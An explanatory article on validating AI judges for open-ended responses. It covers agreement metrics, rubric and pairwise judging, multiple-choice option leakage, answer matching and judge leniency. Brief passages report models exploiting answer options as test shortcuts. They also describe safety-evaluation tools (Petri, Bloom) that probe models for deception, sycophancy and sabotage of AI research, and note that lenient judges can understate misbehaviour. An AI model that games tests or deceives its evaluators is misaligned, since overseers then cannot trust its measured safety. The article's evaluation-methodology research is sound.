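# Validating AI judges on open-ended responses

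## What is an open-ended judge validation task?

In AI evaluation, a judge is a large language model that grades or compares other models' responses. Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them before relying on them. They have the judge rate responses that people have already rated, then measure how closely the two sets of ratings match. This test is called a validation task, and the responses with their human ratings are its validation set. The task is open-ended when its prompts allow several substantively different good responses, as requests for advice, an explanation or a poem do.

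### Why models grade other models

Before AI judges came into use, evaluators had to choose between people and simple programs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Human experts understand what they are grading, but they are expensive, hard to find in large numbers and not always consistent. Programs such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a response shares with a reference text, are fast and repeatable. But they do badly on stories and instructional writing, where a good response may share few words with the reference. Plain text comparison can fail even on short answers. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of "Madison" and "The capital is Madison", which are the same answer but different strings.

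Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the early case for having a model grade answers instead of people. Users strongly preferred chat-trained models to the base models they were built on, yet the two hardly differed in their scores on the standard benchmarks of the day, which were mostly questions with short, checkable answers. So the team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversation questions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The practice spread quickly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, count hundreds of documented industrial deployments, and their own study collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks.

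*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes a similar move in medicine, from multiple-choice exams to open responses on realistic clinical cases. Expert grading time is the bottleneck, so physicians usually write weighted criteria once and a model applies them to every response.

### The parts of a validation task

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Each item consists of a response to a prompt (or two responses, for a comparison), instructions for rating it, and a list of permitted ratings, such as yes/no or win/tie/lose. Several people rate each item, and the researcher merges their ratings into one pooled label, often called a "gold label". The judge then rates the same items, and the researcher calculates its agreement with the pooled labels.

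Studies pool ratings from several people in different ways. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He et al., 2025) takes the majority vote of three raters, while *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports the median of three annotators' ratings on 200 responses. Both methods can hide disagreement. Three raters who give an answer 1, 3 and 5 produce the same median as three raters who all give it 3. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an item is reasonable.

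The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the share of items on which the judge and the human label agree. Researchers often add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Exact match is harsh on a fine scale because it treats a near miss as a complete disagreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. It matched the experts' pooled label on 66.7% of them and came within one level on 98.5%. How good that judge is depends on how much a near miss matters for the job.

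Validation sets tend to be small compared with the number of responses the judge is used to score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses a judge because labelling every response by hand was not feasible, and checks it against one expert's labels on 320 responses. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal AI agents, has a validation set of 48 samples. Two of its authors scored each sample using the same rubric and evidence as the judge, without seeing the judge's score, each other's score or the model's name. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of samples. The judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on 68.8% of samples, and within 0.5 on 91.7%. The two scorers had helped to build the benchmark, so they probably agreed more closely than outsiders would have. Even so, the gap between their agreement with each other and the judge's agreement with them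 is wide enough to explain why the paper does not treat the judge as a substitute for people.

### One request, judged three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. When we look at the daytime sky, we see sunlight that air molecules have scattered. A complete explanation must also cover human colour vision, because skylight contains more violet light than blue (*What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?*, 2026). Nobody can fit all of that into an answer for a child, so every good answer leaves something out.

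Answer A explains the mechanism right away. Sunlight is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow, and tiny bits of air bounce blue light around much more than red, so blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky.

Answer B starts with an experiment to try. If you stir a few drops of milk into a glass of water and shine a torch through it in a dark room, the water looks faintly blue from the side. Air does the same to sunlight, scattering blue more than red. It scatters violet even more, but our eyes don't see violet very well.

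Both answers are sound, and a ten-year-old could follow either. The ranking changes with the reader. Joshi and colleagues use this question to argue that a physics graduate may want to hear about the inverse fourth power of wavelength, which would be useless to most younger readers.

In **pointwise judging**, the judge reads the request and one answer, then gives that answer a mark, such as 8 out of 10. It marks the other answer separately. This takes little compute, since each answer needs only one call to the judge. Zheng and colleagues warn that single marks can fail to reflect subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

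**Pairwise judging.** The judge reads both answers and names the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, which tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Depth and detail favour Answer B. The ten-year-old matters only under the general instruction to prefer the answer that better follows the user's request. Gu and colleagues describe formats with two possible verdicts (one answer must win), three (a tie is allowed) and four (a "both good" tie and a "both bad" tie). With only two, the judge and human raters must pick a winner even if they think A and B are equally good, so a mismatch between them may mean very little. Pairwise judging also takes many more judgments than pointwise marking when there are many models. Comparing ten models with one another takes 45 comparisons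 per prompt, against ten pointwise marks.

**Rubric judging.** Here the judge works through written criteria, usually with points attached. It is normally a form of pointwise judging, with the single overall impression broken into smaller questions. A rubric for the sky request might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that sunlight is a mixture of colours | 3 | Yes | No (only implies it) |
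| States that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses words a ten-year-old knows | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims the sky is blue because it reflects the sea | −5 | No | No |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual way of turning such verdicts into a number:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if it does not. The denominator adds up only the positive points, so a flawless answer scores 1. Answer A gets 12/12, or 1.0. Answer B gets 9/12, or 0.75, if the judge requires it to state the mixture of colours explicitly, and 1.0 if the judge decides that implying it is enough. The criteria make the judge's reasoning easier to inspect, but the scores still depend on which criteria the rubric's author chose. If the author had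 included four points for giving the child something to try, B would have beaten A by 13/16 to 12/16 even under the stricter reading.

With any of these methods, the researcher can also show the judge a reference answer, a response known to be good, such as one by an experienced science teacher. Answer B might look nothing like the teacher's and still deserve full marks. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains AI research agents, allows for such differences. Its judge scores the reference report and the new report separately, and the new one can score higher with a different structure and style.

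A multiple-choice physics question, by contrast, has an answer key, which fixes the only acceptable answer. If the question asks which colour of light air molecules scatter most, and the options are (A) red, (B) yellow, (C) green and (D) blue, the key is D, and a few lines of code can grade every response. A judge that accepts "red" is wrong, whatever the human raters thought. The sky explanation has no answer key, so if the judge prefers response B and most people prefer response A, their preference is the only evidence against the judge.

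An example from Zheng and colleagues has a closed question and an open-ended one in the same conversation. The first turn is a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds (the money supply increases). The follow-up asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One assistant repeated its point about the money supply, while the other developed three examples. GPT-4 understandably preferred the answer with the examples, calling it relevant and accurate, but the first example says bond purchases push interest rates up, when they normally push them down. The set-up had no way to catch this error because the answer key covered only the first turn.

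### Three degrees of openness

"Open-ended" covers quite different situations, and it helps to separate three degrees of openness.

The narrowest open-ended tasks have one right answer that can be worded in many ways, as in Raschka's Madison example. An answer key still exists, and the judge has to recognise the right answer however it is worded.

The sky request is more open, with several defensible answers. Some responses are still factually wrong, such as one that attributes the sky's color to the sea, but accurate responses can differ in content, examples and depth.

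In the most open-ended tasks, the judge assesses only quality. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". A metaphor can be stale or confusing, but it can't be factually wrong.

Chatbot users often make open-ended requests, which allow multiple valid responses. Jiang and colleagues had a model sort short English queries from real chatbot users, which produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. Creative writing made up 58.0% of the open-ended group and explanations of concepts 23.6%, though some queries fell into more than one category. For a sample of the open-ended queries, the team collected 25 human ratings per item, both as scores from 1 to 5 and as pairwise preferences, and the raters often disagreed.

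Openness affects the judge's results too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares a judge's scores with the average of three human raters on three tasks, using a rank correlation (1 means the same ordering, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.575 on image generation, the one task with an external target, but 0.171 on outreach and 0.156 on making up acronyms. The human raters also agreed less on those two tasks, and the paper attributes the low correlations to the subjectivity of the tasks rather than to the judge. That is plausible, but when people disagree this much, the test has little power to tell a good judge from a poor one.

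### Two meanings of "judge score"

People use "judge score" for both the mark a judge gives a response and the measured agreement between the judge's verdicts and people's. A sentence like "scores were higher on the open-ended set" could refer to either.

A judge and human raters can give the same average mark while disagreeing about which answers deserve the good marks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which evaluates a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, reports both average marks and agreement. For correctness, marked from 0 to 2, the judge's average was 1.442 and the human average was 1.240, but their agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.144 (0 is the agreement expected by chance). For groundedness (whether the source documents support the answer), the averages were almost identical, at 1.667 and 1.632, yet kappa was only 0.400.

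A judge can also agree with human labels almost every time without distinguishing accurate responses from inaccurate ones. In one validation sample from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge had to say whether responses described their own work faithfully, and it matched the authors' labels on 102 of 105 (97%). It had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones.

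Each number can therefore be high for its own reasons. Marks rise when the responses are good, but also through leniency, a judge's tendency to mark more generously than qualified people do. Agreement rises when the judge tells good responses from bad ones, but also when nearly all the responses deserve the same verdict, in which case high agreement is not evidence of the judge's skill.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

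Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and it leans on judges in two places.

The first is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of response that scored higher. For mathematics or code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the answer or running tests. *Autorubric* (2026) contrasts such programmatic rewards with rubric-based ones, which a reader can interpret but no program can verify with certainty. With rubric-based rewards, the judge's score is the reward, so a judge that rewards the wrong qualities will train the model to produce them. The choice of judge matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the resulting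 scores varied substantially. Agreement is also an incomplete guide to choosing a judge. Zhang and colleagues found that better judgments did not always produce better models after training, although they measured the quality of judgments against a majority vote of three stronger models, not against human judgments.

AI judges are also used to measure safety. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has used the Petri toolbox in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates situations that might elicit deception or sycophancy from the tested model, and a judge scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to evaluate whether models would sabotage AI research. A companion tool reports the share of conversations that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for a bad behaviour, so a judge that habitually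 gives a 6 where a person would give a 7 makes a model look safer than it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues validated this tool's judge in *Bloom* (2025), using 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Of the 11 judge models they tried, Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation is strong, but the sample was small, with about three transcripts for each of 12 behaviours. The team had also refined its prompts partly around Opus 4.1's mistakes.

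## How do open-ended sets differ from multiple-choice benchmarks?

Open-ended sets lack both the list of options and the answer key that multiple-choice benchmarks have. A format in between, where the model writes its own answer but there is still a key, helps separate the effects of removing each.

| | Multiple choice | Free-form with an answer key | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the score | The option picked | Having the same meaning as the key | The quality of the response |
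| Score from random guessing | 25% with four options | Close to 0 | No fixed floor |
| Partial credit | Rare | Possible | Usual |
| Repeatability | Almost perfect | High for short answers | Depends on the judge |
| Cost of grading | Almost nothing | One short call to a judge | Calls to a judge, plus human ratings to validate it |
| Typical wrong score | A lucky guess or a faulty key | A right answer failed for its wording | A plausible mark that no key can contradict |

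Some benchmarks combine multiple-choice and open-ended questions. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, checks multiple-choice letters with a simple program and sends short answers to a judge that accepts equivalent wording. It scores forms blank by blank and essays by the share of key points they cover.

### How the scoring differs

Random guessing inflates multiple-choice scores by a predictable amount. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing only about 47% of the answers. The score expected from guessing alone depends on the number of options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports values from 12.8% to 37.3% across six video question-answering benchmarks. Similarly, a judge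 that picks randomly between two responses will agree with a person's choice half the time if neither the judge nor the person can call a tie.

Multiple-choice questions also tend to give no partial credit. To measure how close a model came to solving a detective case, *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) has it write its answers and scores each one on a four-point scale.

Multiple choice is attractive mainly because the same letter always gets the same score, though even this depends on the scoring program recognising the letter. Piercy and colleagues scored one set of responses to the QBench-Video benchmark twice. The official scorer gave 17.3% and a more tolerant one gave 50.8%, because 562 of the 868 responses put the letter in brackets, which the official scorer rejects. In the same study, AI judges were fairly repeatable. Rescoring the same outputs three times typically changed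 a result by a few hundredths of a point, but switching to a different judge changed it by as much as 11.9 points.

The two formats also produce different kinds of errors. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators recheck LVBench, a benchmark on long videos, and the annotators changed the correct answer on 313 of 1,530 answerable questions (20.5%). They rewrote the text of the correct option in 219 cases and marked a different option as correct in the other 94. One question listed "RACE TO RESCUE" as both A and D, with only D marked correct. Anyone can look for such errors, and correcting the key once corrects every model's score. When free-form answers are graded by strict text comparison, the usual error is rejecting a good answer in unfamiliar words, as in Raschka's Madison example. Errors in open-ended judging are harder to spot because a wrong mark looks like any other, as when GPT-4 praised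 an answer that had interest rates moving the wrong way.

### Getting the answer from the options

Multiple-choice options give away information about the answer. One item that Piercy and colleagues reprint asks which two materials a person used to stir paint in a coconut shell. Only one of the five options names two materials, so the question can be answered without watching the video. Without the videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% on the benchmark that includes this item, compared with 20% for guessing. Across all six benchmarks, it kept about half of its normal accuracy without the videos. The options don't account for all of this remaining accuracy, since some questions, such as which floor a Tokyo observation deck is on, can be answered from general knowledge.

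In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option after reading only the options, not the question. They then tested it on items held back from training.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
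| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones. The extra options make random guessing less likely to succeed but add clues to the correct answer. In one biology question, the correct option is far longer than the rest. In a question about the entropy of expanding nitrogen, the correct option is "0" and the other nine all carry the unit J/K. Without the options, the model Gemma3-27B wrongly calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the gas's gain in entropy and ignores the equal loss in its surroundings. No option is 2.89, so the list would have shown that this answer was wrong.

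These percentages show how much a model trained to exploit the options can get from them, which is more than an ordinary model will use. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But there is evidence that models also use the options when they can see the question. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares the same calculation problems with and without options. Models often computed a badly wrong value, then picked the nearest option, and in the clearest cases they wrote that their value was not on the list. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, concludes that models trained to reason at length are especially good at using the options.

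Adding options is a weak remedy. In *AgMMU* (2025), an agricultural benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5–10% when the number of options rose from four to six. The paper suggests that the model was working by elimination. Guessing would explain part of the drop, though, since the chance of a correct guess falls from one in four to one in six.

Rewriting the options can work better. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the team converted the options from sentences into a uniform structured format, which removed most differences in style and length, the model's accuracy without the paper fell to 34.0%.

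### Matching answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching, which removes the multiple-choice options but keeps the reference answer. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then compares that answer with the reference, given the question, and judges whether the two match in meaning. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself.

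To test how well this works, they compared several scoring methods with a trusted verdict on each free-form response. For MATH, a set of competition problems, a program gave the verdict by checking whether two mathematical expressions were equal. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are often in words, two authors graded about 800 responses per benchmark, drawn from four models. They used web searches and calculators and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response.

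They measured agreement with Scott's π, a relative of Cohen's kappa:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Here Pₒ is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match, m is the average of the two graders' pass rates, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 70% of the responses are correct and a grader passes all of them. It matches the trusted verdict 70% of the time, but m is 0.85, Pₑ is 0.745, and π is about −0.18, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

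On the hardest MATH problems, answered by the model Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching to the reference, by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching to the reference, by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model assessing each option separately | 0.43 |
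| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In the multiple-choice rows, π compares whether the model got each question right with options and without them. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the mismatches were questions the model got right only with the options. Assessing each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43 because the method often credited the model on the wrong questions.

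The order was the same on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best models at matching responses to a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse. More than 80% of the errors by two strong judges were responses that they passed but the humans failed.

The human graders also compared responses with the reference, because few people could grade such specialised questions without it. The study is therefore good evidence that current models can make this comparison about as well as people, but it can't show that the references are right. It also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by listing several answers.

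Switching from multiple choice to answer matching lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models on the GPQA-Diamond questions suited to free-form answers. The best model scored about 60%, and some models changed rank. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, because models write longer responses when given options. They often solve the problem first, then start again if their answer isn't listed, and this extra text costs more than the matcher.

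### The same items in both formats

Comparing scores from two different benchmarks is a poor way to measure the effect of format, because one may have harder questions. Several studies avoid this problem by giving models the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended formats using 850 pairs of responses to questions about one day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judges compared the answers with the key. All three judges agreed on 94.7% of items, and the models ranked in the same order in both formats.

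*OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of space in first-person video, for instance by recalling which room an object was in. To look more closely at what free-form answers contained, a pilot had GPT-5.4 answer 200 of the questions in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each free-form answer with the key and gave 2 for a full match, 1 for an answer that was right but imprecise, and 0 for one that was wrong or too vague. A second judge agreed with it on whether the answer was fully correct for 96% of items.

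GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% when given answer options. In free form, 90 of its answers were fully correct, 40 partly correct and 70 neither, so strict accuracy was 45.0%. One partly correct answer described pillows lying side by side in rows but missed that the whole arrangement formed a triangle. Multiple-choice scoring gives an answer like that no more credit than a blind guess. With half credit for partly correct answers, the free-form score rises to 55.0%, close to the multiple-choice score.

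That near-tie depends on giving partly correct answers half credit. Giving them a quarter of a point would make the free-form score 50.0%, and three quarters would make it 60.0%. Anything above about 0.53 points would put it ahead of the multiple-choice score. Li and colleagues kept multiple choice for the benchmark because it gives the same result every time and needs no judge.

Piercy and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. They tested four systems on six video benchmarks in both formats. Two judges rated each free-form answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. To compare these ratings with multiple-choice accuracy, they had to set a minimum passing rating.

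| Rating needed to pass | Free-form accuracy | Multiple-choice lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.8% | 13.0 |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 |
| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| 80 | 45.7% | 29.1 |
| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 |

The team chose the threshold of 80 in advance because the judge's instructions describe that score as "mostly correct". The threshold strongly affects the size of the lead because judges gave most answers partial scores rather than 0 or 100. Multiple choice led at every threshold, but by 13 points at one and 42 at another. Some of the lead also comes from the answer key. Its answers were written as options to be picked from a list, so a model that describes the right event in other words can lose marks.

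Another experiment in the study suggests that the rest of the lead comes mainly from seeing the options when giving the final answer. Three of the systems were agents, which search a video step by step before answering. The researchers let them search without the options, then revealed the options only for the final answer. Accuracy came within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. So the options hardly improved the search, but they let the agent recognise an answer it might not have produced unaided.

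Changing the judge can reorder the models as well. Selch and colleagues had eight models describe inconsistencies in their own words, and three judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the known one. Some models moved two or three places depending on the judge. When the judges couldn't see the relevant part of the paper, for example, InternVL 3.5 38B came sixth with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, fourth with GPT-5 and third with GLM 4.5V. Many of the models had similar averages, so small differences in rating were enough to reorder them. The task probably matters too, because it is easier to agree on whether a short news answer matches the key than on how well one description of a flaw captures another.

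A model can score higher in free text than on multiple choice. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tests three models on how urgently patients in 60 cases need care. Two did 5 to 10 points worse in free text. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, did 16.7 points better in free text when the cases were in natural language and 5.0 points better when they were in a structured format. The differences on structured cases were not statistically significant, and 5 points is only three of the 60 patients. But 16.7 points is ten patients, so answer options can sometimes mislead a weak model.

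In most of these comparisons, models score lower when they write their own answers and are graded against an answer key. If models score higher on an open-ended set than on a multiple-choice benchmark, the free-form format alone is unlikely to be the reason. The prompts may be easier, the scoring may give partial credit or set a low pass threshold, or the judge may grade more leniently because it has no answer key.

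### When several answers are good

Answer matching removes the multiple-choice options and still agrees closely with people, but it works only when a question has one right answer.

A matcher checks whether a response means the same as the reference, but the evaluator wants to know whether the response is a good answer. The two checks give the same result when the only good answers are the reference and its paraphrases. If there are other good answers, the matcher marks them as wrong. For example, if the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time" and the reference compares time to a river, a good metaphor comparing time to a thief does not match.

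Adding more reference answers helps only if the list is nearly complete. Suppose a prompt has 20 good answers, all equally likely, and the answer key contains three of them. A model that always gives a good answer will score 15%. When a prompt asks for an explanation or advice, nobody can list every good answer.

Chandak and colleagues say their results don't cover such questions, which they filtered out before measuring agreement. They started with 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and had a model discard those that make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), which left about 5,500. From these they drew 800 for human grading and kept the 493 that both graders thought were specific enough and had a single answer. The filtering noticeably reduced the share of questions from law, psychology and history. The near-human agreement therefore applies to the questions least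 like open-ended ones. For tasks such as summarising and translating, they suggest using judges with rubrics instead.

A question can have many good answers and still be easy to grade. For example, a program can check any answer to "Name an odd number" by dividing it by two. Explanations and metaphors have no such test, so a judge has to assess whether a response is good. This is closer to judging without a reference. Even on mathematics problems with one right answer each, DeepSeek v3's agreement was 0.72 without a reference, compared with 0.98 with one.

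## Why do judges give higher marks when there is no answer key?

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how an answer key affects marks by having judges mark the same responses with and without it. The responses came from three voice assistants. In 313 customer-support conversations, the assistant had to call the right software tool with the right details, such as a hotel search for Portland. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each response correct or incorrect.

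| Assistant | Marked correct with the key | Marked correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 69.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 80.4% | 85.1% |

Hiding the answer key from the judges raised marks by about 5 to 7 points, but leniency doesn't explain the whole increase. When a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, one assistant correctly described Kingston. The key required a document search, so both judges failed the answer when they could see the key. They passed it when they couldn't. The higher mark was fairer in this case because the key was too narrow.

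Human ratings are needed to tell whether the judge is too lenient or the answer key is too narrow. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026), a study covering three languages, found that adding a reference answer to the judge's prompt changed up to 85% of its correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings. Without the reference, the judges tended to pass wrong answers. On the subset that people had also rated, the changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones, so much of the extra credit in that study was due to leniency.

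### Errors that don't show in the response

A response can contain errors that a judge may not notice without an answer key. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested models on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, which they name after their colours, red and green. One model gave slang terms that mean 250 dinars and 1,000 US dollars, and said the names came from inflation after 2003. A native speaker working from a rubric gave this response −26 points out of a possible 37. A judge without the rubric would have to know Iraqi slang to spot the errors, because the false claims are plausible and nothing in the response contradicts them.

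*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much the missing knowledge matters. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's sensitivity (the share of good responses it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it fails). Guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs, a judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor the knowledge it needed, 0.852 with the knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. The knowledge alone gave about three quarters of the improvement that the reference gave, even though the reference has a built-in advantage in this test because a correct response repeats it and is easy to pass.

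### Judges pass what they can't check

Models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a judge without an answer key may find no fault in a wrong answer. Its mistakes can therefore lean towards passing bad responses rather than failing good ones. The judge can try to work out the answer itself, but its marks then depend on whether its solution is right. Without a reference, judges match experts mainly on questions they can answer themselves, according to *No Free Labels* (2025).

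An exam experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows the change from comparing to solving. It used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, covering eight subjects and ranging from short answers to essays. Six model configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort) answered every question and then acted as judges. Lin also gave them two artificial answer sheets, one empty and one containing the official answers. Each judge marked all eight sheets three times, which produced 3,456 marks.

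The choice of judge model hardly affected the marks when judges had the full rubric, which is the official answer plus the scoring criteria where the exam board publishes them. Judges gave the empty sheet zero every time and gave the official answers an average of 0.990 of full marks. More reasoning effort raised the marks a model's answers earned by up to 0.143 of full marks, but it changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.006. Six configurations of stronger models gave almost the same marks as the cheaper ones.

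Lin measures the judges' reliability with an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ⱼ + σ²ₑ)

Here σ²ₐ is the variance in marks that comes from differences between the answers, σ²ⱼ is the variance that comes from some judges being consistently more generous than others, and σ²ₑ is whatever remains, such as one judge's unusually low mark for one answer. An ICC of 1 means that any judge would give an answer the same mark, while an ICC near 0 means that the mark depends on which judge gave it. The ICC compares judges only with each other, so a group of judges could all be wrong and still have a high ICC.

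Lin took twelve questions with detailed rubrics and had the judges mark the same answers again with less and less guidance, to find out which part of the rubric affected their marks.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | ICC | Spread between the models' marks, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
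| Nothing | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, raising marks by 0.016 of full marks. When Lin also removed the official answer, marks rose by 0.074 and reliability fell sharply, although the mark for the sheet of official answers dropped to 0.957. The spread figures are medians over the five questions on which the models' answers clearly differed in quality.

Removing the answer key narrowed the spread between the models' marks on some questions but not others. The spread was 108% and 102% of its full-rubric value on a mathematics question and a civics question that a judge can work out for itself, but it fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge can check only against the key. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because the judges were now solving the questions and better solvers made better judges. Without the key, the low-effort GPT-5.6 Luna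 judge's marks differed from the full-rubric marks by 0.143 on average, and the high-effort judge's by 0.114.

Twelve questions is a small sample, and the judges marked each answer only once in the two reduced conditions. Three of the twelve were essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer that could be removed, so the rise of 0.074 probably understates the effect on questions that had a key. No people marked the answers, so the rise is relative to the official standard and not to the marks a Taiwanese examiner would have given.

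### Marks crowd together

An answer key also shows the judge what an answer worth full marks looks like. Without one, the judge has to set that standard itself, and its marks tend to cluster in a narrow range.

Six of Lin's 24 questions had no published scoring criteria, and five of those had no official answer either. The ICC on these six was 0.466, compared with 0.944 to 0.983 on the other groups of questions. It was lower because the models' average marks were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.043 against 0.22 to 0.28 elsewhere. The judges disagreed about as much as they did on the questions with detailed rubrics. The gap between the highest and lowest mark for the same answer averaged 0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 on those questions.

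The ICC is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between answers, so it falls when the answers' marks are closer together, even if the judges disagree just as much. Suppose disagreement between judges adds a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' marks have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.0484 / (0.0484 + 0.0025), or 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 0.043, it is 0.00185 / (0.00185 + 0.0025), or about 0.43.

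The missing rubric may not be the whole cause, because most of the six questions were writing tasks. In Lin's study, the six models' essay scores stayed close together at every level of guidance, and were within 0.04 of one another even with a 26-level rubric. Perhaps six capable models write equally good essays, or perhaps the judges can't tell better prose from worse, and only human markers could settle which is true.

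Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* by using responses whose relative quality is known. They took 5,000 prompts from a training dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and had 12 judges rate each response by itself, without a reference answer. Preferred responses often got more than 8 out of 10, but two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges default to generous ratings because most responses look strong in isolation.

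Marks that cluster in a narrow range produce ties. The table gives results for two of the judges, measured against the preferences of another model, GPT-4.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tied | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
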